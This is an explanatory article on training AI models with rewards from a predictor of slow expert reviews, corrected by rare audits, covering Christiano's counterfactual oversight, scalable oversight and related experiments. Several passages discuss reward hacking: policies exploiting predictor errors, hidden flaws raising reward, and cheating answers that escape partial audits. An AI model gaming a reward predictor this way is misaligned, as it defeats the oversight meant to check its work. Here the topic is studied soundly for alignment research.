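# Training AI on Predicted Verdicts of a Slower, More Thorough Review

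## Why training cannot wait for a careful review

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by giving its outputs a numerical score, called the reward, and updating the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely. It works best where a program can compute the reward in a moment, for example by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. Much of the work people would like AI to do has no such test. An expert may need days to establish whether a research plan is sound or an engineering report contains a serious mistake, but training needs the reward within minutes.

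One proposal for closing that gap is to train a second model to predict what the expert would eventually conclude. The prediction serves as the reward immediately, and experts carry out the actual review on only a small sample of outputs, to keep the prediction accurate. The idea goes back to the AI control blog that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote in the mid-2010s. It has become more pressing because language models now produce long, specialized work faster than anyone can check it.

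### What the reward does

The policy is the AI model being trained. At each training step, it produces a batch of outputs, often several for the same task, and each output receives a reward. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. The update pushes the probability of each output up or down in proportion to r − b, where r is the output's reward and b is a baseline, commonly the average reward of the outputs for that task. If that average is 0.6, an output with a reward of 0.9 becomes more likely and one with a reward of 0.3 becomes less likely. The updated policy then produces the next batch.

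Each batch depends on the previous update, so a slow reward delays every later batch. Developers could continue training and add the scores when they arrive, but by then the scores would reflect the behavior of an earlier version of the policy.

When no program can compute the reward, developers usually train a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score outputs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents this way to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Non-experts compared pairs of short clips of behavior, and a model fitted to those comparisons supplied the reward. The agents never saw the games' real scores, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues turned the approach into a general research program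 with two parts, learning a reward function from the user's feedback and training an agent on it.

Comparisons of that sort are quick judgments, which take only seconds or minutes each, so people can make them for many outputs. A person can see at a glance which of two simulated robots is walking, but not whether a long technical report is right.

### Twenty thousand reports

Suppose a policy writes 20,000 technical reports during training, and an expert needs 20 hours to check each one properly by reading the sources, rerunning the calculations and discussing the doubtful parts with a colleague. Such a check is an extended review, a thorough examination that takes hours to weeks of expert work and whose conclusion counts as the standard. That conclusion is the verdict, V, a number from 0 (the report fails) to 1 (it passes).

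Reviewing all 20,000 reports would take 400,000 hours, or about 200 experts working full time for a year. If training consists of 100 steps with 200 reports each, even a developer who could afford 200 experts and gave each of them one report per step would wait two and a half working days for every step, and the run would last 250 working days.

Now suppose that the developer can pay for 4,000 hours. Spread evenly, that comes to 12 minutes per report, which buys a quick judgment and little more. Concentrated on 1% of the reports, it buys 200 extended reviews at the full 20 hours. The proposal takes the concentrated option, then uses a model to carry what those 200 reviews reveal over to the other 19,800 reports. It runs as a loop:

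1. The policy writes a report.
2. A predictor estimates the verdict from whatever is available at once, such as the task, the text of the report and perhaps a quick judgment. Its output is the predicted verdict, written P. For this report P might be 0.7.
3. The training program uses P as the reward immediately, and the policy updates.
4. With a small chance, written q, the program also sends the report to an expert for an audit, which is an extended review that someone really carries out. Here the audit probability q is 0.01, and a random draw settles which reports go.
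5. When the audit ends, V joins the predictor's training data. Updating the predictor with fresh audit results from the current policy's outputs is recalibration. The predictor then scores the next reports with the correction built in.

The predictor is a reward model that learns to predict the outcome of a 20-hour review, which only 1 in 100 reports will ever receive. Ordinary reward models learn to predict quick judgments.

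A good predictor should be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the reports it scores at 0.8 pass the extended review. But calibration alone isn't enough for training. If 30% of all reports would pass, a predictor that gives every report 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, yet the policy can't learn from it because the reward minus the baseline, r − b, is zero for every report. The predictor also has to separate good reports from bad ones.

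In a fast run, much of the training can finish before the first audit does. If each of the 100 steps takes an hour, an audit that starts on Monday morning ends around midday on Wednesday, about halfway through the run. Until then, the policy trains on the initial predictor, including its mistakes. Continued training can then raise P while V stalls or falls, which is overoptimization. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained language models on grades from a model about as strong as the policy, with a much stronger model as the expert. The expert's score rose at first, but overoptimization set in within a few hundred steps.

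### The human in the counterfactual loop

In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano began with how to supervise machines that act on their own, such as systems that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or make war, rather than with training rewards. People usually discuss three arrangements: the machine acts without supervision, it does what a person tells it to do, or a person watches and can override it. Christiano added a fourth, in which the machine consults a person very rarely and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have told it to do.

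Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability; Christiano's example was 0.001%, or one time in 100,000. On heads, the system gives a person the relevant context and collects an answer, possibly long after the decision. On tails, it asks no one. In both cases, it predicts the answer the person would give if the coin came up heads, and it acts on that prediction as if the person had given it. "Counterfactual" refers to this answer, which the person would have given if asked. As long as the predictor cannot foresee the coin flip, its task is an ordinary conditional prediction of the person's answer given heads.

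Because so few questions reach a human overseer, one person can oversee a great many machines and think about each question for far longer than a supervisor who had to answer them all. The machines can also act in seconds on questions that would take a person hours. Christiano suggested that a group, or at the extreme a whole democracy, could be the overseer, since there is so much time to reach each answer.

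Christiano gave two reasons to keep the probability of consulting overseers above zero. The first is that overseers who never review anything forget how, although he thought this a weak constraint, since one person reviewing a few decisions a day could cover a warehouse of thousands of machines. The second is that the predictor needs data, and how much depends on how well it understands people in general. Someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to any plan that involves dropping them, without having seen examples of dropped boxes. A weak system lacks this background and may need regular consultation. The running example assumes a weaker predictor and an audit probability a thousand times Christiano's 0.001%. At his rate, runs of 20,000 reports would average one audit every five runs.

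The strongest claim in the post concerns blame. With a strong predictor, Christiano argued, any failure of the system traces either to the predictor or to a mistake that would have happened under human oversight anyway. In the vocabulary of the reports, write T for a report's true quality on the same scale from 0 to 1. The error in the reward then splits exactly:

P − T = (P − V) + (V − T)

The gap P − V comes from the predictor's errors, and audits measure it directly because an audited report has both numbers. The gap V − T comes from the reviewers' errors. More hours per review should shrink it, but more audits won't reveal it, because an audit only returns V. This account of where errors come from seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't imply that the errors are small. It also describes a system that acts on predictions, whereas a policy under training adapts to them, which can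 lead it toward the reports on which P is too high.

Christiano expected a system with a weak predictor to make mistakes a human overseer would have caught, but not to fail because its goals differed from the overseer's. He described this as separating human judgment from human preferences, with the machine using its own, possibly poor, judgment to serve the person's preferences. A weak predictor might still do better than a live human when decisions are hurried or emotional, because it tries to predict the answer the person would reach after careful thought. Christiano proposed testing this by recording the circumstances of a decision, letting people deliberate on it at length, and checking whether the machine or a person on the spot better predicts their conclusion.

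Christiano conceded that predictors might not be good enough for the systems people want to oversee, but argued that a predictor never needs superhuman ability, so adequate ones would certainly exist by the time AI reached broadly human level. That argument is more convincing for short deliberations than for long ones. An expert as able as the reviewer, given one minute with a report, often cannot foresee what 20 hours of checking will turn up, so matching human ability isn't obviously sufficient when the predictor has to answer in seconds. Christiano also acknowledged that the predictor adds one more place where human involvement can fail. He considered this a minor addition, since a flexible system trying to cut people out of the loop would have many opportunities to do so under any form of oversight.

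### Reward on a small fraction of episodes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues including Christiano, moved the idea from decisions to training. It calls the general problem scalable oversight, in which the designer can evaluate the system's behavior properly, but only with too many resources to do it often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot. The designer cares about how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Training has to rely on signals that are easier to get, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot can satisfy those signals while doing something the detailed inspection would have penalized.

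Amodei and colleagues framed the problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, drawing heavily on an essay from Christiano's blog. It resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes (an episode is one complete attempt at the task), while its performance still counts on all of them. In one version, the agent can ask for the reward on the episodes it would learn most from; in another, the episodes are chosen at random. The simplest method is to learn only from the episodes with visible rewards, which Amodei and colleagues expected to be very slow. In the running example, it would mean discarding 19,800 reports and training on 200. The aim is to learn almost as fast as if every reward were visible. The first approach they listed was to train a model to predict the reward and use its estimates for the other episodes, with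 some allowance for their lower reliability. As a first experiment, they suggested simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes.

Amodei and colleagues also hoped that the arrangement would encourage honesty. An agent that wants a high score from the rare, reliable evaluation benefits from frequent feedback that tracks it, and hiding a mess under the rug only makes that feedback less accurate. This assumes the agent is pursuing the rare evaluation and treats the frequent feedback as evidence about it. In the loop above, the policy receives P itself as the reward, so a hidden flaw that the predictor misses raises the reward until recalibration corrects the error.

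### Oversight as a question of cost

The phrase "scalable oversight" has since acquired a second, more demanding sense. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) uses it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills the task requires. Even a reviewer with unlimited time might get the answer wrong in that situation. Recursive reward modeling is one response, in which people train AI assistants to help them evaluate the next, more capable AI, then train a reward model on those assisted evaluations. Assisted reviewers may still fail against an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither the judge nor an honest opponent can find in a feasible amount of time.

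Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organization Redwood Research argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that researchers had concentrated too much on outputs beyond human understanding. He thought the more central case was an AI that takes very many actions, any one of which people would eventually understand if they spent long enough on it. The practical question is then how much human labor a developer can spend on each action. For an arbitrarily subtle action the distinction disappears, since an action that would take the project's whole budget to review is in effect beyond review. But Shlegeris expected much of the risk to come from early powerful models that are not far beyond human ability. With those, it seemed implausible that a dangerous action would go undetected if the entire budget were spent on reviewing it, and very plausible that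 it would go undetected with the ordinary amount of labor per action. The discussion under the post uses the example of a code change written by an AI. A reviewer has to rate its quality and make sure that it adds no vulnerability, which may require understanding parts of the code base, the new tests and the record of how the AI worked.

Shlegeris also distinguished two ways a review process can fall short. Its throughput is too low if the budget does not cover enough labels (the scores or preferences the review produces). Its latency is too high if the labels come too late, which makes training that learns as it goes less effective. In the running example, the 400,000 hours are a throughput problem, and the two and a half days per step are a latency problem, which would remain even if experts worked for free. Using a predictor to supply the reward eases both problems, but recalibration still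 has to wait for people.

Ye and Benton place their work in the setting where experts could still judge the outputs, but the policy produces them too quickly and in too large a volume for this to be practical. In their runs, training directly on the expert's scores produced strong gains on both tasks and used on the order of 100,000 scored samples. That is feasible when the expert is another AI model, but human experts spending 20 hours on each sample would need two million hours.

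That figure may change. Shlegeris pointed out that how much a developer can spend on each label depends on how many labels a powerful model needs, and that if larger models learn more from each one, the best strategy may be to buy far fewer and spend much more on each. If a policy could learn its job from 2,000 reports instead of 20,000, the same 4,000 hours would cover an audit of one report in ten.

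## How a slow judgment is predicted

The loop depends on a model that can read a technical report in seconds and estimate the verdict that 20 hours of checking would produce. Its developers first have to decide whose verdict it should estimate, because the same report might pass with one expert, fail with a panel of five, and contain a mistake that none of them would find.

### Whose verdict

*Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans's talk about an early attempt to build such predictors, makes one person's conclusion the target. Alice reads a political statement, and the predictor has to estimate what she would believe about it after five days of research and deliberation. Other people's opinions can serve as clues to her conclusion. Evans gave two reasons for not using the truth of the statement as the target instead. Many of the judgments people want from AI depend on preferences, so no fact settles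 them. Even for political claims, the available labels came from expert fact-checkers, who are sometimes wrong.

In practice, the difference between one person and a panel is smaller than it looks. Suppose the expert for each audit comes at random from a pool, and the verdicts that the whole pool would give a particular report have an average of m and a variance of s². The expected squared error of a prediction P is then

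E[(P − V)²] = (P − m)² + s²

The predictor cannot reduce s², the variance of the verdicts, so its best answer is m, the average verdict of experts who judge independently. If the same expert does every audit, the predictor learns that expert's habits instead.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains expert ratings of 951 critiques of arguments in philosophy, AI safety and politics. Cooper rated 946 of them, so the dataset mostly records one person's view. For a random subset of 52 critiques, four to six people gave ratings independently, then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing and revising them. The researchers measured the distance between sets of ratings with a weighted average of the gaps, where 0 means identical ratings. Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 away from the panel's final average, and the ratings Cooper revised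 before the discussion were 0.077 away. GPT-5, the best of the AI models tested, was 0.169 away. Part of a model's apparent error against a single rater therefore comes from the rater having judged too quickly.

A system that predicts experts' opinions may still fail to predict the facts. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three AI systems built to predict experts' opinions on whether scientific findings would hold up in a repeat study. The systems matched the experts' opinions modestly well, but they couldn't tell the findings that replicated from the ones that didn't. For the technical reports, there is little choice but to predict V, because an audit provides no better measure of the facts.

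### What the predictor reads

The most obvious inputs are the report, the task and any record the policy leaves of how it worked. Evans added people's quick judgments. In the talk's main example, Alice gives a claim by Mitt Romney about cutting the government of Massachusetts a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute and 20% after about five minutes. These early guesses are poor, but they move toward the 0% she gives after full research.

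Quick judgments can provide many rough labels for training the predictor when full verdicts are scarce. When the predictor scores a new output, a quick judgment of that output can also provide information that the predictor might not be able to extract from the text. This second use adds a cost for every output. One minute of an expert's time on each of the 20,000 reports comes to 333 hours, which costs as much as about 17 extended reviews.

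A language model used as the predictor can also reason in writing before it gives a number. This takes more computation, and the number varies from one attempt to the next, so developers often average several attempts. Developers can use the 200 audits to fine-tune the model, which means adjusting its parameters, or they can put audited reports and their verdicts into its prompt.

### Why an honest probability is the best answer

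Training also needs a loss, the quantity that the predictor learns to make small. Squared error, (P − V)², is the usual choice, and its advantage is easy to derive. Suppose that V is either 0 or 1, and that, given everything the predictor can read, a report has a chance p of passing. The expected loss for answering P is

p(1 − P)² + (1 − p)P² = (P − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the answer, and the first is zero only when P = p. If p is 0.7, the average squared error is 0.21 for an answer of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.5, and 0.30 for 1. The average absolute error, |P − V|, isn't generally lowest at P = p. In the same example it is 0.42 for an answer of 0.7 and only 0.30 for an answer of 1, so a predictor trained on it would learn to answer 0 or 1 whenever it leaned either way.

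The Brier score is the average squared error over many forecasts of yes-or-no events. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) calls the score strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get the lowest expected loss only by reporting what they believe. Someone who answers 50% every time scores exactly 0.25, which is a useful baseline.

The same property leads an ill-informed predictor to answer near the middle of the scale. Cooper and colleagues describe a model that is right 80% of the time on ratings that are all 0 or 1. It scores better by answering 0.17 and 0.83 than by answering 0 and 1, and a weak enough model may do best by answering 0.5 almost everywhere. On their data, only a few frontier models had a lower squared error than a constant guess of the average rating, a bit over 0.3. A policy learns slowly from predictions bunched this closely, but learning quickly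 from confident mistakes would be worse.

Cooper and colleagues cared mostly about which critique was better, so they preferred a measure of ordering, the weighted pairwise ranking error. For every two critiques of the same position, the error is zero if the model orders them as the expert does, and otherwise it is the difference between the expert's two ratings. The score is the average of these errors, so ranking a terrible critique above an excellent one raises it far more than swapping two mediocre ones. This is close to what reinforcement learning needs, since the baseline compares outputs for the same task.

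### Many cheap labels, few full verdicts

In 2016 Christiano proposed arranging labels by the effort they take to produce, with many quick labels at the lowest level and few full verdicts at the highest. Evans drew the same arrangement as a grid, with questions down the side and people and time limits along the top. Most of the squares for 20-second judgments are filled in, fewer for one-minute and five-minute judgments, and very few for final answers. The predictor fills in the missing final answers. Recommendation systems solve a version of this problem with only one level of judgment when they estimate how a person would rate a film from other people's ratings.

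The ladder rests on the assumption that quick judgments are informative but not as good as slow ones. This was supported by a pilot in which participants recruited online compared estimated quantities and judged political statements. An uninformed guess would be right about half the time on either task. On the quantities, the average of the quickest judgments was right 59% of the time and the average of the slowest 79%. On the political statements, the figures were 56% and 65%. Evans also held the total cost of human time fixed and varied how to divide it between quick and slow judgments. Putting almost all of it into the quickest judgments produced worse predictors than a mix with a larger share of slower ones.

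### The 2018 experiment

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues published the full study, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, in 2018. They built a website where volunteers gave probabilities under successive time limits. In the Fermi task, volunteers judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, or whether the population of Moscow times the angle between a clock's hands at 1:45 is less than 15 million. They couldn't look anything up, and had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 to revise it, and another 180 for a final one. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a statement by a politician or journalist was true. They could use a search engine, and the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

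The Fermi data contained 18,577 judgments by 619 people on 2,379 questions, and the Politifact data contained 7,974 judgments by 594 people on 1,769 statements. A third of the Fermi judgments were the slow, final ones. The task was to predict a particular person's slow judgment on a particular question, and the score was the mean squared error.

To imitate a ladder of labels, the researchers hid most of the slow judgments from the training data. In the light version, 10% of the question-and-person pairs kept a slow judgment. In the heavy version, only 3% did, and another 7% kept a medium one. The best method overall was a Bayesian regression that pooled everyone's answers to a question and ignored who gave them.

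| Mean squared error | Nothing hidden | Light hiding | Heavy hiding | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.138 |
| Politifact | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.137 |

The constant answer scores better than 0.25 here because the targets are people's probabilities, which often fall strictly between 0 and 1. With 97% of the slow judgments hidden, the Fermi regression lost 40% of its advantage over the constant, and the Politifact regression lost a little under a third. Keeping most of the advantage is encouraging for the idea of collecting few full verdicts, but the advantage was small even with nothing hidden. In that case, the typical miss on Fermi questions was about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.37 for a predictor that had no information. Neural networks built for the task did barely better than the constant.

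The researchers gave a method called "Clairvoyant" the correct answers, and it predicted that every person would agree with them with full confidence. Its error was 0.216 on Fermi and 0.242 on Politifact, far worse than always answering 50%, because people hedge. If a statement is true and a volunteer puts it at 60%, predicting 100% gives an error of 0.16, while predicting 50% gives only 0.01. For a true statement, predicting 100% beats predicting 50% only when the person ends up above 75%, and the error is very large when the person is confidently wrong. A second version had the same answers but predicted the probability that people typically give to true or false claims. Its error fell to 0.111 on Fermi and 0.112 on Politifact, where it beat every ordinary method.

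Knowing the facts helps a predictor only if it can use them to predict what reviewers will say. A predictor of V that lowered P because it noticed a flaw in a report would lose accuracy if the reviewers reliably missed that flaw.

Evans and colleagues acknowledged that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test of prediction methods. The slow judgments were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than they had hoped, so a predictor could add little. They also couldn't distinguish real differences between people from noise, so methods that learn what each person knows could not help. Half the volunteers answered five questions or fewer, and the data were consistent with the best two-thirds of them being equally skilled. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the models couldn't learn from the wording which questions would be hard, and the language models they tried overfitted. They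 suggested using tasks where longer thought improves accuracy more, collecting far more judgments per person, and either gathering millions of mostly fast labels or choosing a subject on which pretrained language models were already useful.

### Ratings of arguments

Later progress has addressed the last of those suggestions. Language models now have enough background knowledge that a few hundred expert ratings can make a difference, as the critiques collected by Cooper and colleagues show. Rating a short critique takes an expert 5 to 15 minutes, so these judgments are only moderately slow, but they are hard. One argument in the dataset is meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of it is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three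 experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, presumably because the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, but Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to train such mistakes away. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9 and no written reasoning. The final rating was the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The loss pushed those probabilities toward a bell curve centered on the expert's rating. If the researchers had trained only on the average, the model could have matched a mid-scale rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. The curve also allows for the expert's own uncertainty, since the loss is only slightly higher when the model favors a digit next to the expert's rating.

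In a small comparison before fine-tuning, Qwen's ranking error was 0.108 without reasoning and 0.100 with it. Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, scored 0.065 and 0.050. Fine-tuning for three passes through the training set closed about half the gap to Opus on critiques that Qwen had not trained on, and often brought it level with Sonnet 4.5. Three passes were too few. On one data split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes and to 0.053 after twelve, even though the longer run used only 262 critiques.

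Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. Among model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the untrained model scored 29% at 0.9 or higher, and the trained model scored none that high. For equally poor critiques written by people, the untrained model gave such scores to 10%. One explanation is that the untrained model overrated fluent, confident prose and training taught it to discount the style. The improvement survived when the researchers reworded the critiques, so memorized phrasing doesn't explain it, although other surface cues might. Nobody had written these critiques to earn high scores from this judge, and the researchers expect that a model trained to do so would find many ways to exploit its weaknesses.

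### Results of AI experiments

Experiments on AI systems are a useful test because running them shows whether a prediction was right. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how much a proposed change, such as a different training recipe, would improve an AI system. The verdict is the measured gain. The 2,653 experiments took 171,862 hours on high-end graphics processors, or about 65 hours each, so predicting a verdict well instead of running the experiment saves a good deal of money.

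Claude Opus 5 made the predictions twice for each kind of experiment, once from its general knowledge alone and once with records of earlier experiments of the same kind in its prompt. The rank correlation in the table measures how well the predicted order matches the real one, from 0 for no relation to 1 for the same order. Each pair lists the figure without records first.

| Kind of experiment | Earlier records | Experiments predicted | Average error | Rank correlation |
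|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model (bits per byte) | 320 | 160 | 0.029 → 0.020 | 0.62 → 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model (bits per byte) | 536 | 125 | 0.020 → 0.009 | 0.46 → 0.78 |
| Mathematics distillation (percentage points) | 180 | 100 | 1.58 → 0.91 | 0.43 → 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code (percentage points) | 34 | 115 | 5.98 → 4.17 | 0.48 → 0.62 |
| Speeding up a model's responses (tokens per second) | 457 | 98 | 13.19 → 1.34 | 0.54 → 0.88 |

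Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts text, and distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Adding records of past verdicts raised the average correlation across the five kinds of experiment from 0.51 to 0.77. The records helped much more than extra reasoning did. For the first kind of experiment in the table, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89. Of 13 language models, the weakest with records (0.64) beat the strongest without them (0.62).

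Records from other environments helped too, though less. Over five language-model training setups, they raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 when the model saw nothing from the setup it was predicting. A simpler method that averages the results of the most similar past experiments did badly at this. In one case it predicted a gain of 0.018 from a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's parameters, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But the new setup already used Muon, and the change made results worse by 0.036. Opus 5, with no records, had predicted that it would make them worse by 0.035. Christiano expected this kind of background understanding to reduce a predictor's need for data.

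A predictor with a high overall correlation can still make errors among the best candidates. Those errors matter most because training pushes a policy toward whatever the predictor rates highest. Wang and colleagues tested this by having each method pick three experiments out of 16 and measuring how much gain it missed. With records, the language model missed 58% less gain on average. On the experiments about response speed, however, the simple averaging method missed less than the language model (1.62 tokens per second against 2.53), even though its correlation was lower (0.62 against 0.88). *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) adds the real outcomes of a few top-rated proposals to the records for a similar reason.

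### Replications and peer review

Predictions about other people's research are weaker. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes reproducible research, ran a competition to predict whether published findings would replicate, meaning that a new study would find them again. Teams received each claim, key statistics and hundreds of earlier replication outcomes to train on, and gave each claim a score from 0 to 1. The center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports that in the first round, ten teams scored 132 claims from the social and behavioral sciences, and all of them did worse than a constant 0.5, which gets a Brier score of 0.25.

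After the organizers released those outcomes as extra training data, all 15 teams in the next round beat the constant. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the organizers' preprint on both rounds, reports a median accuracy of 51% in the first and 63% in the second. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* (2026) sets a Brier score consistently below 0.20 as the standard for a useful tool. Prediction markets, in which people bet on the outcomes, scored 0.220 on the replications analyzed in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*.

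Teams did worse in the last round, where only 8 of 15 beat the constant prediction on 41 claims about health behavior, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. They could still tell which claims were more likely to replicate, since 61% of their top-rated fifth did, compared with 29% of the bottom fifth. But their calibration got worse, especially on the most confident predictions. The organizers suspect that the teams had anchored on the earlier replication rates of 52% and 55%, while the rate for the new claims was 46%. The sample is small, but it illustrates why a predictor calibrated on last month's outputs can be off on this month's.

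Peer review scores are hard to predict because reviewers often disagree. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that the scores two reviewers gave the same paper at ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, correlated at only 0.18. If each score is a shared opinion plus independent personal noise, even a perfect forecast of the shared opinion would correlate at √0.18, or about 0.42, with a single reviewer's score, and at about 0.68 with the average of four. GPT-5.1's correlation of 0.26 with individual reviewers, on a sample of 60 papers, is therefore better than it sounds, since the most it could be expected to reach is about 0.42. Claude Sonnet 4.5's correlation was 0.12, which could be chance.

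Averages and final decisions are easier to predict. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) tested a commercial reviewing tool on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, with hypotheses registered in advance. It measured the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen accepted paper higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, where 50% is guessing. The tool reached 82% with a small model and, on 100 of the papers, 87% with a larger one. Its scores correlated with the average reviewer rating at 0.52 and 0.60. The sample deliberately included a much higher share of accepted papers than the conference, including 50 of the very best, and this wider spread of quality makes high correlations easier to get. The company that sells the tool also ran the study. *AiraXiv* (2026) reports 78% on the same measure in another platform's test of its own AI reviewer.

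A one-paragraph prompt asking the larger model for a score did nearly as well as the whole tool, at 80%, and the difference could have been due to chance. The rest of the tool mainly made the scores more consistent. The spread between repeated runs was 0.7 points out of 100, compared with 2.8 for the prompt alone. Georgantas recommends using the scores only to flag weak submissions. The conference had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest-scoring fifth, but also 18% of those in the highest-scoring fifth.

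### Viewers who were never asked

YouTube's video recommendations use a modest version of this scheme on a very large scale. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and it counts time spent on videos rated four or five stars as valued watch time. Since most viewers never get a survey, the company trained a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would respond. The survey answers are much scarcer than data on clicks and viewing time, but they reflect a more considered judgment.

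The difficulty is that the data contain far more behavior than survey answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes several systems that reconstruct the missing answers from what people watched and clicked. It argues that most approaches still rely on such behavior, which makes it hard to keep them in line with the few real answers. A star rating also involves little extended review. Evans and colleagues gave an example of the harder problem in 2018. A student may enjoy an online lecture and rate it highly, then discover only after hours of tracking down its sources that it is full of errors.

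## What the real audits do

The training loop records many tasks, reports, predicted verdicts and updates, but this record doesn't show where the predictor is wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved a version of this for training with a fixed automatic check that accepts or rejects each answer. They compared a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some accepted answers are wrong. The check accepts the same answers in both cases, so the policy gets the same rewards and leaves the same record. Any test that uses only the record must therefore flag both cases equally often. Even someone who knows that some accepted answers are wrong can't reliably tell from the record which ones they are. A developer could learn more from an audit, which examines some of the answers carefully.

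The 200 audits in the running example can be used to correct the predictor while P alone sets the reward for every report, as in the loop described earlier, or their verdicts can be included in the reward. The second use has a mathematical guarantee that the first lacks, but the guarantee has a major drawback.

### A reward that is right on average

The simplest way to put verdicts into the reward is to give each audited report V and every other report P. This barely helps. If P is 0.8, V is 0 and the audit probability q is 0.01, the report's average reward is 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, so 99% of the error remains. To remove the error on average, each audit has to count for the 99 similar reports that nobody audited, which means multiplying the correction by 1/q:

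R = P + (A/q)(V − P)

Here A is 1 if the report went to audit and 0 if it didn't. A equals 1 with probability q, so the average of A/q is 1, and the average of R is P + (V − P) = V, however inaccurate the predicted verdict P is.

The variance takes one more step. For a given report, only A is random, and its variance is q(1 − q). R multiplies A by (V − P)/q, so the variance of R is q(1 − q) × (V − P)²/q², or

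Var(R) = ((1 − q)/q)(V − P)²

With q = 0.01, the first factor is 99. The table shows what happens to three reports that the predictor scores at 0.8.

| Verdict V | Reward if audited | Reward if not audited | Average reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −79.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 63.4 |
| 0.9 | 10.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 20.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 3.96 |

Even when the prediction is off by only 0.1, the reward has a standard deviation of about 1, the full range of the verdict scale.

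The guarantee holds only if every report has a known, nonzero chance of an audit and that chance doesn't depend on the verdict. The predictor must also produce P without having learned from the verdict that corrects it. Updating the predictor between audits is fine. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) proves that such an estimate stays unbiased, meaning right on average, if each new verdict corrects a prediction made only from earlier verdicts.

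Statisticians have found this formula several times. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, trace it to survey sampling in the 1970s, causal inference in the 1990s and prediction-powered inference in machine learning in 2023. In reinforcement learning, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) combined a model of the reward with a model of how an earlier system chose its actions. A doubly robust estimate is correct if either model is correct. In the audit scheme, the developer sets q and therefore knows it exactly, so the average is correct even if the predictor is useless.

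### Why developers prefer to correct only the predictor

Most of these statistical methods estimate a single number, such as the pass rate of all 20,000 reports, and the noise shrinks as they average over many cases. Training uses each reward individually. Suppose the policy writes four reports for one task, the predictor scores each at 0.8, and one of them is audited and fails. Their rewards are −79.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, which average to a baseline of −19.2. The update pushes the failed report down with a strength of 60 and the other three up with a strength of 20 each, regardless of their quality. Ordinarily, rewards differ from the baseline by a few tenths. These pushes would average out over a long enough run, but this run has only 200 audits.

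Developers often control extreme rewards by clipping them or dividing the rewards in a group by their spread. Either step breaks the guarantee, because the average of a clipped or rescaled reward is no longer V. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked this out in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* for GRPO, a common training method that compares several answers to the same task and usually divides by the spread. One huge negative reward makes the spread huge too, so the penalty for the caught answer is capped while every other answer in the group is pushed up slightly. In a group with four cheating answers and four honest failures, auditing everything would push the cheating answers down by 0.468 on the paper's measure, but the corrected reward with partial audits pushed them up by 0.016 on average.

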